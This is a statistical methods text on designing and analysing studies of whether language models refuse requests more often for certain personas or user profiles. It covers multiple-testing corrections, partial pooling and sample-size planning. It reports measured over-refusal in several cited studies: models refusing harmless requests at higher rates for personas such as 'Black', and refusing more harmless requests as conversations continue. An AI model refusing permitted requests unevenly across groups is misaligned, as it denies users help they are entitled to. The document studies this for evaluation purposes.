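Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues collected data with this kind of layered structure but analysed them with an ordinary logistic regression. They combined each of 12,701 texts with ten random choices of persona and wording, then gave the resulting 127,010 inputs to sixteen open-weight models at temperature 0, producing about two million responses. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to rate a text's politeness or offensiveness. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

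The inputs asked how, for example, "a Black person" or "a Muslim person" would label the text. They did not say that the user was Black or Muslim. A refusal may therefore reflect reluctance to speak for a group rather than unequal treatment of users.

Refusal rates varied widely with each factor:

| Factor | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (offensiveness task) | Qwen2.5-32B, 0% | Llama2-13B, 87.4% |
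| Task (average over models) | sentence inference, 1.4% | offensiveness, 14.7% |
| Persona (average over models and the two rating tasks) | able-bodied, 4.2% | Black, 14.7% |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of refusals shifts when one factor is known. The language model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. They conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effects of personas.

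The ranking depends on which models and tasks a study includes. The two Llama 2 models refused far more often than the others on the offensiveness task, so leaving them out would have made the choice of model look less important. Personas ranked third, but adding one still raised refusal on the offensiveness task by 12 to 17 points in four of the models.

The regression has terms for persona, task, wording and language model, but none for the text, and its standard errors are not clustered. It therefore treats up to 160 responses to the same text (ten variations for each of 16 models) as independent. This matters most for the comparison between tasks, because each text belongs to only one task. If responses to the same text had a correlation of just 0.1 after accounting for the other factors, the design effect would be 1 + 159 × 0.1, or 16.9, and the correct standard error would be about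 four times as large. The differences between tasks are probably large enough to remain statistically significant even then.

The omission matters less for personas because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues assigned them at random, which spread the texts that provoke refusals fairly evenly across the 15 personas. A bigger problem is that the regression gives each persona a single coefficient for all 16 language models. With the Black persona, the older Llama models refused 47.9% of the time and the Gemma 2 models 9.4%, while Qwen1.5-32B refused most often with the non-binary and transgender personas. A random slope for persona by language model would measure this variation and the uncertainty in predictions for a new model.

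The coefficients also show why log-odds are hard to interpret. The coefficient for the Black persona is 2.62 relative to an atheist persona, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 13.7. But on the two rating tasks, the average refusal rates were 14.7% for the Black persona and 4.5% for the atheist persona, a difference of about 10 points and an overall odds ratio of only 3.7. The coefficient also does not show how much the Black persona raises refusal compared with no persona.

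The results also show separation. The coefficient for Qwen2.5-32B, which never refused, is −19.34 and not statistically significant, while the much smaller coefficient of −0.47 for Llama2-7B is significant. Both are relative to Llama2-13B, the model that refused most. The regression penalised large coefficients, which should prevent such values, but the penalty was evidently too weak. A reader who looked only at significance would conclude that Llama2-7B differs from Llama2-13B and that Qwen2.5-32B might not, even though it never refused.

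## What changes when many profiles are tested?

Suppose the evaluator adds 19 more profiles to the running example and compares each of the 20 with the same no-profile responses. That takes 8,400 responses, one for each of the 400 prompts in 21 conditions. Even if no profile affects refusal, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting no false positives in 20 tests would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The evaluator would have a 64% chance of finding at least one profile that seems to change refusal.

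These tests are not independent, because any error in the shared baseline shifts all 20 gaps together. With the sampling noise of 0.025 assumed earlier and no real effects, each gap has a variance of 0.025 + 0.025 per prompt. Half of that variance comes from the baseline, which all the gaps share, so any two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason and Robertson, 2020) uses the same value for trials that compare several drugs with one equally large control group.

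The correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive to about 42%. The average number of false positives is still one (20 × 0.05), so they tend to come in groups. A study with any false positives averages about 2.4 of them, compared with 1.6 if the tests were independent. *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in medicine. Three profiles that all appear to raise refusal may seem to confirm each other when a single baseline that was low by chance produced all three results.

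Running the baseline five times adds only 1,600 responses and cuts the baseline's contribution to each gap's variance from 0.025 to 0.005. This makes every gap more precise and lowers the correlation between gaps to 0.17.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose the 20 tests give these five p-values and 15 others above 0.10. Profile E is the one from the original running example, with its mid-p value of 0.024. The other columns show the limit that each method sets for a p-value in that position:

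| Profile | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.00263 | 0.0050 |
| C | 0.0078 | 0.0025 | 0.00278 | 0.0075 |
| D | 0.0095 | 0.0025 | 0.00294 | 0.0100 |
| E | 0.024 | 0.0025 | 0.00313 | 0.0125 |
| Significant profiles | A to E | A | A, B | A to D |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each one uses a threshold of 0.0025. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance of any false positive is therefore at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

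Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. To see why this keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, suppose 15 of the 20 profiles have no effect. Before its first false positive, the method can have found at most the five real effects significant, so the limit at that point is no higher than 0.05/15. The chance that any of the 15 p-values falls below 0.05/15 is at most 15 × 0.05/15, or 5%.

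Both methods control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. Holm's method never yields fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice for p-values. Bonferroni is still convenient for confidence intervals, which extend 3.02 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Each p-value's limit is 0.05/20 times its position in the list. The method accepts the last p-value that is within its limit and all those before it. Profile D passes, so profile C counts too, although C misses its own limit. The 5% is an average over many studies, and a particular list of four significant results could contain two false positives. The original proof assumed independent tests, though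 later work extended it to some kinds of dependence.

Profile E's gap is not significant under any of the three methods. With a standard error of 1.31 points, it would have to be about 4.0 points instead of 3 to pass the Bonferroni limit.

Software often reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's method gives 20 × 0.0004 for profile A, 19 × 0.0026 for B and so on, but any adjusted value that would be lower than the one before it is raised to match, which can produce ties. *evalci* reanalyses the MMLU scores of nine models, applying Holm's method to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, but all three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The tests were unpaired because only overall scores were available, and a paired analysis might have separated some of these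 models.

Which error rate to control depends on how the results will be used. Wason and Robertson suggest controlling the family-wise rate when picking a single best treatment and the false discovery rate when looking for several that work. In their simulations, the methods differed with five or more treatments but barely with three. For refusals, Holm's method suits a public claim that a model treats a named profile differently, because one false claim does real damage. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of profiles for further study.

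### Shuffling the conditions

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. A permutation test can instead use the dependence in the data. If no profile has any effect, the 21 responses to a prompt are interchangeable, which suggests this procedure:

1. For each prompt, shuffle the 21 responses among the 21 conditions.
2. Calculate the 20 gaps from the shuffled data and divide each by its standard error.
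3. Record only the largest result, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the value that the largest result exceeds 5% of the time.

A gap in the real data is significant if it exceeds that value. All 20 shuffled gaps still share a baseline, so the cutoff accounts for their correlation. Here the cutoff would be about 2.9 standard errors, or a p-value limit of 0.0037 instead of Bonferroni's 0.0025. Dunnett's test calculates the same cutoff from a formula, assuming normal distributions. Molloy and colleagues call this test the best correction for a shared control group.

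The gain is modest in this example, but it grows when the tests overlap more. Suppose the evaluator labels every response with two judges and tests both sets of labels. Bonferroni would correct for 40 tests, even if the judges almost always agree. Shuffling whole responses, with both labels attached, preserves that agreement, so the second set of labels barely raises the cutoff.

Related prompts again need care, so all five wordings of a request should get the same shuffle. The cutoff is exact only if no profile has an effect. Shuffling spreads refusals from a profile with a very large effect into the other conditions, which can distort the cutoff for the other profiles. The evaluator can remove profiles that have already passed and repeat the procedure with the rest.

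### Which tests belong in one family?

A study with 20 profiles, eight models and three categories of prompt has 480 possible tests. If nothing has any effect, about 24 of them will be significant at the 5% level. The right number to correct for depends on the claim:

| Claim | Tests in the family |
|---|---|
| A profile chosen in advance raises refusal on average | 1 |
| At least one of the profiles changes refusal by this model | 20 |
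| This profile changes refusal by at least one model | 8 |
| Any significant cell of the full table is a finding | 480 |

Researchers who choose the family after seeing the results can easily pick one that keeps a favoured result significant. In Yildirim's study, one change was significant in a family of three models but not in a family of eight. Guidelines for the US Institute of Education Sciences cite the argument that researchers should choose their families before analysing the data, to prevent such manipulation.

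Molloy and colleagues propose a way to decide whether comparisons in a clinical trial are related. Comparisons of several doses of one drug belong to the same family, because success with any dose would support a claim that the drug works. Comparisons of drugs that work in different ways do not, since nobody would correct for multiple testing if the drugs were in separate trials. Similarly, ten biographies of disabled users form one family if a significant result for any of them would support the claim that the model treats disabled users differently. Profiles from ten unrelated groups could be ten separate questions, but evaluators rarely give all ten equal attention. If the summary will mention whichever groups turn out to be significant, they are a single family in practice.

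Zhang and colleagues, in their study of irrelevant images, grouped 69 tests into nine families, one for each claim. They used Holm's method in seven families and Benjamini-Hochberg in the two broadest searches, one of which looked for image properties that affect refusal. Only two results lost significance after correction, both in the main family of ten models. One was a 9-point rise in refusal with a p-value of 0.0117. Four stronger effects in that family had already been found significant, so Holm's limit for this one was 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the families after collecting the data. As a check that doesn't depend on the grouping, they also applied Bonferroni to all 69 tests, and 36 stayed significant, including the main effect in the four models that showed it most clearly.

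When many profiles are tested on many models, applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the whole grid limits the share of false positives among significant cells. It does not limit the share of profiles with no real effect among those with at least one significant cell. *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (2015) describes the same problem in genetic studies that test many variants against many traits.

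For example, suppose 4 of 20 profiles affect all eight models, the other 16 affect none, and the study detects all 32 real effects. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% would add about 1.3 false cells on average, a small share of the roughly 33 significant cells. But those false cells will usually belong to profiles with no effect, so a list of "profiles that affect at least one model" would have four correct names and often one or two wrong ones. Running the method separately for each profile does not solve this. It is better to test each profile across all models first, then look at individual models only for the profiles that pass.

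### How different would identical profiles look?

Many studies rank profiles by refusal rate, and one will come first even if no profile has an effect. With sampling noise of 0.025 and 400 shared prompts, each refusal rate has a standard error of √(0.025/400), or 0.79 points. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is 3.73 standard deviations. The most and least refused of 20 profiles with no effect would therefore differ by about 3 points on average, as much as the gap in the running example. With 100 profiles, the difference would be about 4 points.

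The ranking is still unreliable when the profiles have small real differences. Suppose their true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The most refused profile will appear about 1.7 points above the average, but its true rate will be only about 0.5 points above it. It came first partly because its noise happened to be positive, so its measured rate is biased upwards. The same caution applies to Chargers fans, who were refused most often among the fans of every NFL team in the study by Li and colleagues.

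A correction for 20 tests limits the chance of declaring a false effect, but it does not remove this bias from the size of the gap. To do both, the evaluator can pick the most refused profile from the first run, then collect new responses for that profile and for the baseline. The new study has only one test, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies. The estimate should come from the new responses alone, because combining them with the old ones would bring back part of the bias. New prompts are better than a rerun of the old ones, because the profile may also have ranked first because those particular prompts drew unusually many refusals for it. If a second run is too expensive, the evaluator can choose the profile on half of the prompts and test it on the other half, though both steps will be less precise.

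Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem with models. They scanned five open-weight models for an effect of a blank image and chose Qwen3-VL-8B for further tests because it was the only one with a large effect. An effect selected this way could easily have been a fluke, and a fluke would have shrunk sharply when they measured it again. The effect stayed about the same size across three separate collections, in which the blank image raised the model's refusal rate by 32, 28 and 29 points.

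### Does partial pooling make corrections unnecessary?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that effects in social research are almost never exactly zero, so the usual focus on false positives makes little sense. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or greatly misjudging its size. Traditional corrections widen the intervals but don't reduce exaggerated estimates. Partial pooling instead shrinks chance differences, so fewer comparisons are significant.

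Their algebra shows how. Let *σ* be the standard error of each profile's estimate and *τ* the standard deviation of the true effects. Pooling multiplies the difference between two profiles by *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²), but it multiplies the standard error of that difference only by the square root of the same factor. The number of standard errors between them therefore shrinks by

1/√(1 + *σ*²/*τ*²)

Without pooling, two profiles 3 points apart, each with a *σ* of 0.79, differ by 2.7 standard errors. Pooling reduces this to 1.4, which is not significant, if *τ* is 0.5 points, but only to 2.5 if *τ* is 2 points. The amount of correction therefore depends on how much the profiles really seem to differ, whereas Bonferroni depends only on how many there are.

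Gelman and colleagues tested this on simulated data modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. When the true effects varied little compared with the noise, ordinary comparisons between pairs of schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign. When the true effects varied twice as much, the share with the right sign rose to 86% for ordinary comparisons and 96% for the multilevel model.

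These simulations compare schools with each other. Testing profiles against no profile is different, because pooling moves each estimate towards the average of all profiles, which may be far from zero. Suppose the average profile raises refusal by 3 points, *τ* is 2 points, and one profile has no effect. If that profile's estimated gap has a standard error of 1.31 points, an ordinary test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a rise in refusal. Pooling increases that chance to about 9%, because it moves the estimate up towards the average.

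Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials of one drug in five groups of patients. They set the cutoff for a standard multilevel model so that each group had a 10% chance of a false positive if the drug worked in none of them. When the drug worked in one group, the false positive rate in the others rose to 16.9%. When it worked in two, three or four groups, the rate ranged from 21.6% to 42.1%. A modified model that shares information only between groups with similar results stayed close to 10%, but gained less power from pooling.

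Other simulations are more favourable to pooling. In one from *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023), a multilevel model kept the family-wise error rate below 2.5% without a stricter cutoff as the number of tests grew. Pooling can therefore control false positives in such conditions, but unlike Holm's method, it does not guarantee control for every set of true effects.

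Gelman and colleagues could fairly reply that a profile with no effect is a rare exception if most profiles raise refusal by about 3 points, and that the model makes fewer errors overall. That is true if the assumed distribution is right. It is less convincing if 15 profiles have no effect and five have large ones, since a single bell curve describes that mixture poorly. They acknowledge that suitable models become harder to build with several kinds of grouping at once. They also concede that a traditional correction "may not be such a bad idea" for a study of whether attractive parents have more daughters, where true differences are close to zero and the data allowed about 20 comparisons.

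Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019) argue in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* that the frequentist framework offers no way to tell relevant corrections from irrelevant ones. Greenland and Hofman (2019) reply in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that no abstract statistical rule can do this, because the choice depends on the purpose of the study. They think the dispute is mostly about how serious different errors are. They favour multilevel models for estimating many related effects, but note that these don't settle how serious a false positive is. They regard the Bonferroni correction as justified only when real effects are rare and false positives are far more serious than missed effects.

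Pooling seems better when an evaluator wants to estimate the effects of many similar profiles, such as 50 biographies written from one template, and no single result matters much. Holm's method or a permutation test is safer for a few specific accusations, especially if most profiles plausibly have no effect. An evaluator can also report pooled estimates in the main table and corrected tests for any profile highlighted in the summary.

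### 162 personas and seven models

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, show how much a study of this kind depends on its comparison group. They told seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, to adopt 162 personas in 12 categories. The instructions, such as "You are a gay person", described the model's role rather than the user. They then had the models answer questions on knowledge, social bias and attitudes, and rate the toxicity of tweets. They identified refusals by searching for stock phrases.

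For each model and dataset, Luz de Araujo and Roth used Cochran's Q to test whether refusal differed between personas. Every result was significant (p < 0.001) except the one for Zephyr on rating how racist tweets were (p = 0.49). Using one test for all personas avoids the problem of running 162 separate tests, but a significant result shows very little, because a single unusual persona is enough to produce it. The personas included Adolf Hitler, which had the highest average refusal rate of any political figure, at 12.1%.

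Their second comparison is more informative. They gave the models 30 control personas ("helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it) to see how much refusal varies with wording alone. They called a category disparate if the standard deviation of refusal rates was larger across its personas than across the controls. The number of disparate categories ranged from 4 of 12 for GPT-4 to all 12 for one of the Mistral models. Ideologies, political figures and specific professions were disparate in all seven models, and race and sexuality in six.

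This criterion makes no allowance for chance. If personas varied no more than paraphrases, a category would still exceed the controls roughly half the time, so GPT-4's four categories are no evidence of disparity. The agreement between models is stronger evidence. If each result were a coin toss, a category would count as disparate in at least six of seven models about 6% of the time, so we would expect fewer than one such category out of 12. Luz de Araujo and Roth found at least five. This calculation overstates the evidence somewhat because it treats the models as independent, although they all received the same personas and questions.

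The wording of a persona could affect refusal rates more than the group it named. One Gemma model refused 28.7% of the time when assigned the persona "black person" and 3.0% when assigned "african-american person". Still, "black person" had the highest refusal rate of the racial personas in five of the seven models, averaging 9.0% compared with 4.3% for "white person", the next highest.

Later studies also find that refusal rates vary by persona, but the pattern depends heavily on the model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also found the highest average refusal rate for the Black persona, yet some of their models never refused with it. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) compared male and female personas in four Chinese models, using a separate t-test for each prompt template. Wherever the difference was significant, the models refused more with female personas. False positives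 would tend to fall in both directions, so this consistency is some evidence of a real effect, although errors shared between the templates could also produce it. Refusal also fell when the same prompt was repeated, so a ranking could depend on when each persona's responses were collected.

Refusal rates also change with the length of a conversation, so a ranking of personas based on single prompts may not hold later on. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with a persona initially refused more harmless requests and answered more unsafe ones than models without a persona. As the conversations went on, they refused more unsafe requests, moving towards the rate of models without a persona. In conversations about the persona, they also refused more harmless requests over time.

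## How many prompts, profiles and samples are needed?

The paired analysis of the running example found a significant 3-point gap with 400 prompts, but if the profile really raises refusal from 12% to 15%, a paired study of that size has only about a 62% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to the usual 80% takes about 610 prompts if both conditions use the same ones, or about 2,030 per condition if they use different ones.

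### From two error rates to a number of prompts

An observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false positives to 5%. If the true gap is *δ*, the observed gaps scatter around *δ*, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the significance cutoff:

*δ* − 0.84 standard errors = 1.96 standard errors

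So *δ* must equal 2.80 standard errors. If *V* is the variance per prompt, the standard error is √(*V*/*n*), and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*δ*² = 7.85 × *V*/*δ*²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the study needs about a third more prompts.

In an unpaired design, *V* is the sum of the two binomial variances, 0.1056 + 0.1275 = 0.2331. The evaluator therefore needs 7.85 × 0.2331/0.03², or about 2,030, prompts per condition. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses the same formula for a 5-point difference around 50%, where the variance is largest, and gets about 1,600 samples per side.

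In a paired design, *V* is *ψ* − *δ*², where *ψ* is the share of discordant pairs. With 7% discordant pairs, *V* is 0.0691 and *n* is 603. McNemar's test sets its cutoff as if there were no gap, so a slightly better formula uses *ψ* alone in the first term:

*n* = (1.96√*ψ* + 0.84√(*ψ* − *δ*²))²/*δ*²

This gives 608 pairs. Miettinen's formula gives about 580. Düvel and Kopiez (2022) describe that formula for listening experiments in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, where they compare four methods and find similarly small differences. For a one-sided test with 20% discordant pairs split two to one, the methods gave between 269 and 299 pairs. Düvel and Kopiez advise planning for the higher figures.

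The version of McNemar's test affects the number of pairs needed about as much as the sample-size formula does. The exact test, which Fagerland and colleagues advise against, would need roughly 670 pairs in the running example.

### Counting model calls

The number of prompts is only part of the cost. These designs all have about 80% power to detect a rise from 12% to 15%, using the variance components assumed earlier:

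| Design | Prompts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in each condition | 4,060 | 4,060 |
| Same prompts, one response per condition | 610 | 1,220 |
| Same prompts, five responses per condition | 254 | 2,540 |
| Five wordings per request, design effect of 2.2 | 1,340 | 2,680 |
| 20 profiles and a shared baseline, Bonferroni correction | 1,160 | 24,360 |

If another model labels the responses, the number of calls doubles.

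Sampling five responses per prompt reduces *V* from 0.0691 to 0.0291. This requires 356 fewer prompts but more than twice as many calls, so it makes sense only if prompts are expensive. The design effect multiplies the number of prompts needed. The 1,340 prompts come from 268 separate requests. The Bonferroni correction for 20 profiles raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors, which nearly doubles the number of prompts needed. The model also has to answer each prompt in 21 conditions.

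An evaluator with many profiles can save calls by collecting repeated responses only for the baseline, since every comparison uses it. With five baseline responses and one response per profile for each prompt, about 815 prompts and 20,400 calls are enough.

An evaluator who uses five wordings per request and samples five responses per prompt needs about 990 prompts if the profile has the same effect on all five wordings. Multiplying 254 by the design effect of 2.2 gives only about 560 prompts. This is too low because the design effect of 2.2 is for single responses, and averaging the responses to each prompt raises the intraclass correlation.

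### Smaller gaps and other shares of discordant pairs

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. The required number is also roughly proportional to the share of discordant pairs. The table shows the pairs needed for 80% power with one response per condition, rounded to the nearest ten:

| True gap (points) | 5% discordant | 7% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
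| 1 | 3,920 | 5,490 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 2 | 980 | 1,370 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 | 430 | 610 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 | 150 | 220 | 310 | 630 |

Two expected refusal rates narrow the choice of column but don't settle it. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the discordant share. The lower limit is the difference between the two rates, which occurs when every change goes in the same direction. The upper limit is *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 2*p*₀*p*₁, which occurs when the two responses to a prompt are unrelated and pairing therefore gains nothing. For rates of 12% and 15%, the limits are 3% and 23.4%, and the required number of pairs ranges from about 260 to 2,040.

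Standardised effect sizes can hide this assumption. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned a paired comparison of a chatbot with and without an added safety layer. The target effect was a Cohen's *h* (a measure of the distance between two proportions) of 0.20, which gave a sample size of 197 conversations per model. This is 7.85/0.20² rounded up, which is correct for paired data only if the correlation between the two conditions is about 0.5. With no correlation, the study would need twice as many conversations. An *h* of 0.20 is also hard to interpret because it can mean a rise from 12% to 19% or from 50% to 60%.

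### A correction to Miller's example

Miller gives the paired formula in a more general form:

*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*²ₐ/*K*ₐ + *σ*²ᵦ/*K*ᵦ)/*δ*²

Here *ω*² is the effect heterogeneity, the two *σ*² terms are the sampling noise in each condition, and *K*ₐ and *K*ᵦ are the numbers of responses per prompt. In the worked example, there is no sampling noise, *ω*² is 1/9 and the target is a 3-point difference, so the formula gives 969 questions. Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000.

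The 1/9 does not follow from the example's own assumptions. Each model's expected score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. An even spread from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the difference is

1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12

That reduces the requirement from 969 questions to about 727. The same error affects a second example, where 198 questions have a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one response per question and 7.5 points with ten. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8. The paper's public listing shows only the original version from November 2024, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the figures of 13.2 and 7.5.

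The error does little harm because it makes studies larger than necessary. Treating 1,000 prompts as a universal rule is a bigger risk. If 7% of pairs are discordant, a refusal study needs about 610 prompts to detect a 3-point gap but 5,490 to detect a 1-point gap.

### How many profiles?

A claim about users in general also needs enough profiles. Suppose the evaluator writes *J* biographies, each with and without a sentence about a health condition, and asks *n* prompts with every version. If the effect of the sentence has a standard deviation of *τ* between biographies, then

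variance of the gap = *τ*²/*J* + *H*/*n* + *S*/(*nJ*K)

As before, *H* is the effect heterogeneity between prompts and *S* is the sampling noise of both conditions. The formula assumes that a biography with a larger effect has it on all prompts equally. For a 3-point gap, the standard error must be at most 3/2.80, or 1.07 points. With a *τ* of 2 points and one response per combination, these designs reach it:

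| Biographies | Prompts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no number is enough | – |
| 5 | 840 | 8,400 |
| 10 | 323 | 6,460 |
| 20 | 229 | 9,160 |

Ten biographies require the fewest calls of these choices. Five require far more prompts to make up for the uncertainty about biographies, while with 20, the prompts limit how much precision the extra calls can add. The calculation treats *τ* as known and uses the usual cutoff of 1.96, so it is too optimistic for five biographies and slightly too optimistic for ten.

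### Finding power by simulation

Formulas become unreliable when a design combines few profiles, related prompts and a correction for many tests. The evaluator can instead simulate the whole study:

1. Run a pilot, for example 50 prompts with ten biographies, both versions of each, and two responses per combination.
2. Estimate how much refusal varies between prompts, how much the effect varies between prompts and between biographies, and how large the sampling noise is.
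3. Create an artificial dataset of the planned size. Give each prompt a refusal probability, add the gap to be detected, and add random deviations for the prompt and the biography. Then draw each label as a weighted coin toss.
4. Analyse the artificial data exactly as planned for the real data, including clustering and any correction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 2,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, with a margin of error of about 2 points.
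6. Repeat everything with a gap of zero. About 5% of the results should be significant.

Step 6 matters because a faulty test can appear powerful. For example, treating repeated responses as independent makes more of the simulated studies significant, whether or not there is an effect. Step 3 can inflate the average gap, because many prompts have refusal probabilities near 0% and negative probabilities are cut off at zero. The evaluator should therefore check that the artificial data still have the intended gap.

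In *Panel data and experimental design*, Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2020) show why planning and analysis should make the same assumptions. They study economic experiments that measure the same people or firms repeatedly. A common sample-size formula assumes that any two measurements of the same unit are equally correlated, but measurements close together in time are usually more alike. In their simulations, studies planned with this formula were far too large when there were few measurements and far too small when there were many, even though the final analysis was correct. A refusal study has the same problem if it clusters by request in the analysis but ignores requests when choosing the sample size.

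Sample sizes from ready-made tools also need checking. The quick calculation in *evalci* is for two unrelated proportions, so it would give more than three times the number of prompts that the paired running example requires. The library also has a simulation option with a setting for how strongly the two sets of results are linked, but its documentation describes this setting as a simplification that gives only a rough indication.

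### How far can a pilot be trusted?

Suppose a pilot with 100 prompts has seven discordant pairs. The Wilson interval for the discordant share runs from 3.4% to 13.7%, so the number of pairs needed to detect a 3-point gap could be from about 300 to 1,200. If the pilot instead had 400 prompts and 28 discordant pairs, the range would still be about 420 to 860.

A small number of profiles gives only a rough estimate of the variation between profiles. If five profiles have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 5.7 points, assuming a normal distribution. The number of profiles needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it could be more than twenty times as large at the top of that interval as at the bottom. With ten profiles and the same standard deviation, the interval is 1.4 to 3.7 points.

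*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises adding a margin for this uncertainty. One way is to plan with a value from the upper part of the interval. Another is to recalculate the sample size partway through, using only the number of discordant pairs and not their direction. If the profile has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to go in either direction, whatever the total, so this check does not increase false positives.

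A pilot gives a poor estimate of the gap itself. With 100 prompts and 7% discordant pairs, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points, so a true gap of 3 points could easily appear as 0 or 7. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, add that people tend to follow up on pilots with interesting results, which are likely to overestimate the gap. It is safer to plan the study around the smallest gap that would matter to users. But Gelman and Carlin warn that this gap can also be larger than the true one, and a study planned around 5 points will usually miss a true gap of 2.

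### What existing prompt sets can detect

An evaluator who uses a published set can't choose the number of prompts, so the useful calculation is the minimum detectable effect. The table gives it in percentage points for one response per condition and a single test:

| Pairs | 10% discordant | 15% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| 176 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
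| 250 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The figures for 100 pairs are rough because they rely on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against for samples this small.

If a model refuses nothing in the baseline condition, every discordant pair goes in the same direction, and it is better to count refusals directly. The exact test then needs at least six refusals with the profile to reach significance. For an 80% chance of six or more, the expected number must be about eight, or a refusal rate of roughly 8% with 100 prompts, 4.5% with 176 and 3% with 250.

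The row for 176 pairs applies to Yildirim's study of mental health disclosure. In the three comparisons where we can reconstruct the discordant pairs, they made up 14% to 16% of all pairs, so a single test could reliably detect a gap of about 8 points. A Bonferroni correction for eight models raises that to about 10 points, and the clustering of tasks in groups of four raises it further. The largest effect of the disclosure sentence itself was 8.0 points, so the study could easily have missed real effects of the size it observed.

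In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did a power calculation for testing 30 to 190 possible biases per model. They changed one attribute of a job, loan or university application and used McNemar's test to compare the model's decisions. With 400 pairs, 20% of them discordant, they could detect a difference of 6.3 percentage points in a single test, but only 9.2 points at the 0.001 threshold needed for so many tests. They therefore used 766 to 2,500 pairs per attribute, and the effects they found averaged 3.4 points.

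Calculating power in advance can change a study's design. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, plan to test whether models refuse requests about some Iraqi communities more often than others. They had intended to use 30 pairs of requests. If 30% of the pairs were discordant, there would be only nine, and 80% power on the exact test would require them to split about 91% to 9%. They raised the number to 50 pairs, which gives 15 discordant pairs and a required split of about 84% to 16%. The minimum detectable effect falls only from about 25 to 20 percentage points.

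Even those figures are too favourable for Alseelawi and Aljumaily's plan. The calculation is for one uncorrected test, but they will accept a finding only if it is significant after Holm's correction in two complete runs. That rule protects well against false positives, but it reduces the power to detect the stated effects to below 80%.

Reporting the minimum detectable effect also helps readers interpret a nonsignificant result. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of stored memories with 172 paired items, observed a difference of 0.009 on its main scale but could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It therefore treats the result as inconclusive and estimates that detecting a difference as small as 0.009 would require 10 to 15 times as many items.

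### Prompts near the refusal boundary

Some prompts provide much more information than others. If a profile multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.35 on every prompt, a prompt with a 50% refusal rate rises to 57.4%, while one with a 1% rate rises to 1.35%. Detecting this effect with 80% power would take about 700 prompts of the first kind or 15,000 of the second.

Borderline prompts help only if the effect is larger on them. If a profile added 3 percentage points to every prompt's refusal probability, detecting the effect would take about 4,350 prompts at a 50% refusal rate, where the noise is greater, compared with 420 at 1%. But a uniform rise of 3 points is hard to imagine, because it would have to include harmless requests that the model otherwise never refuses.

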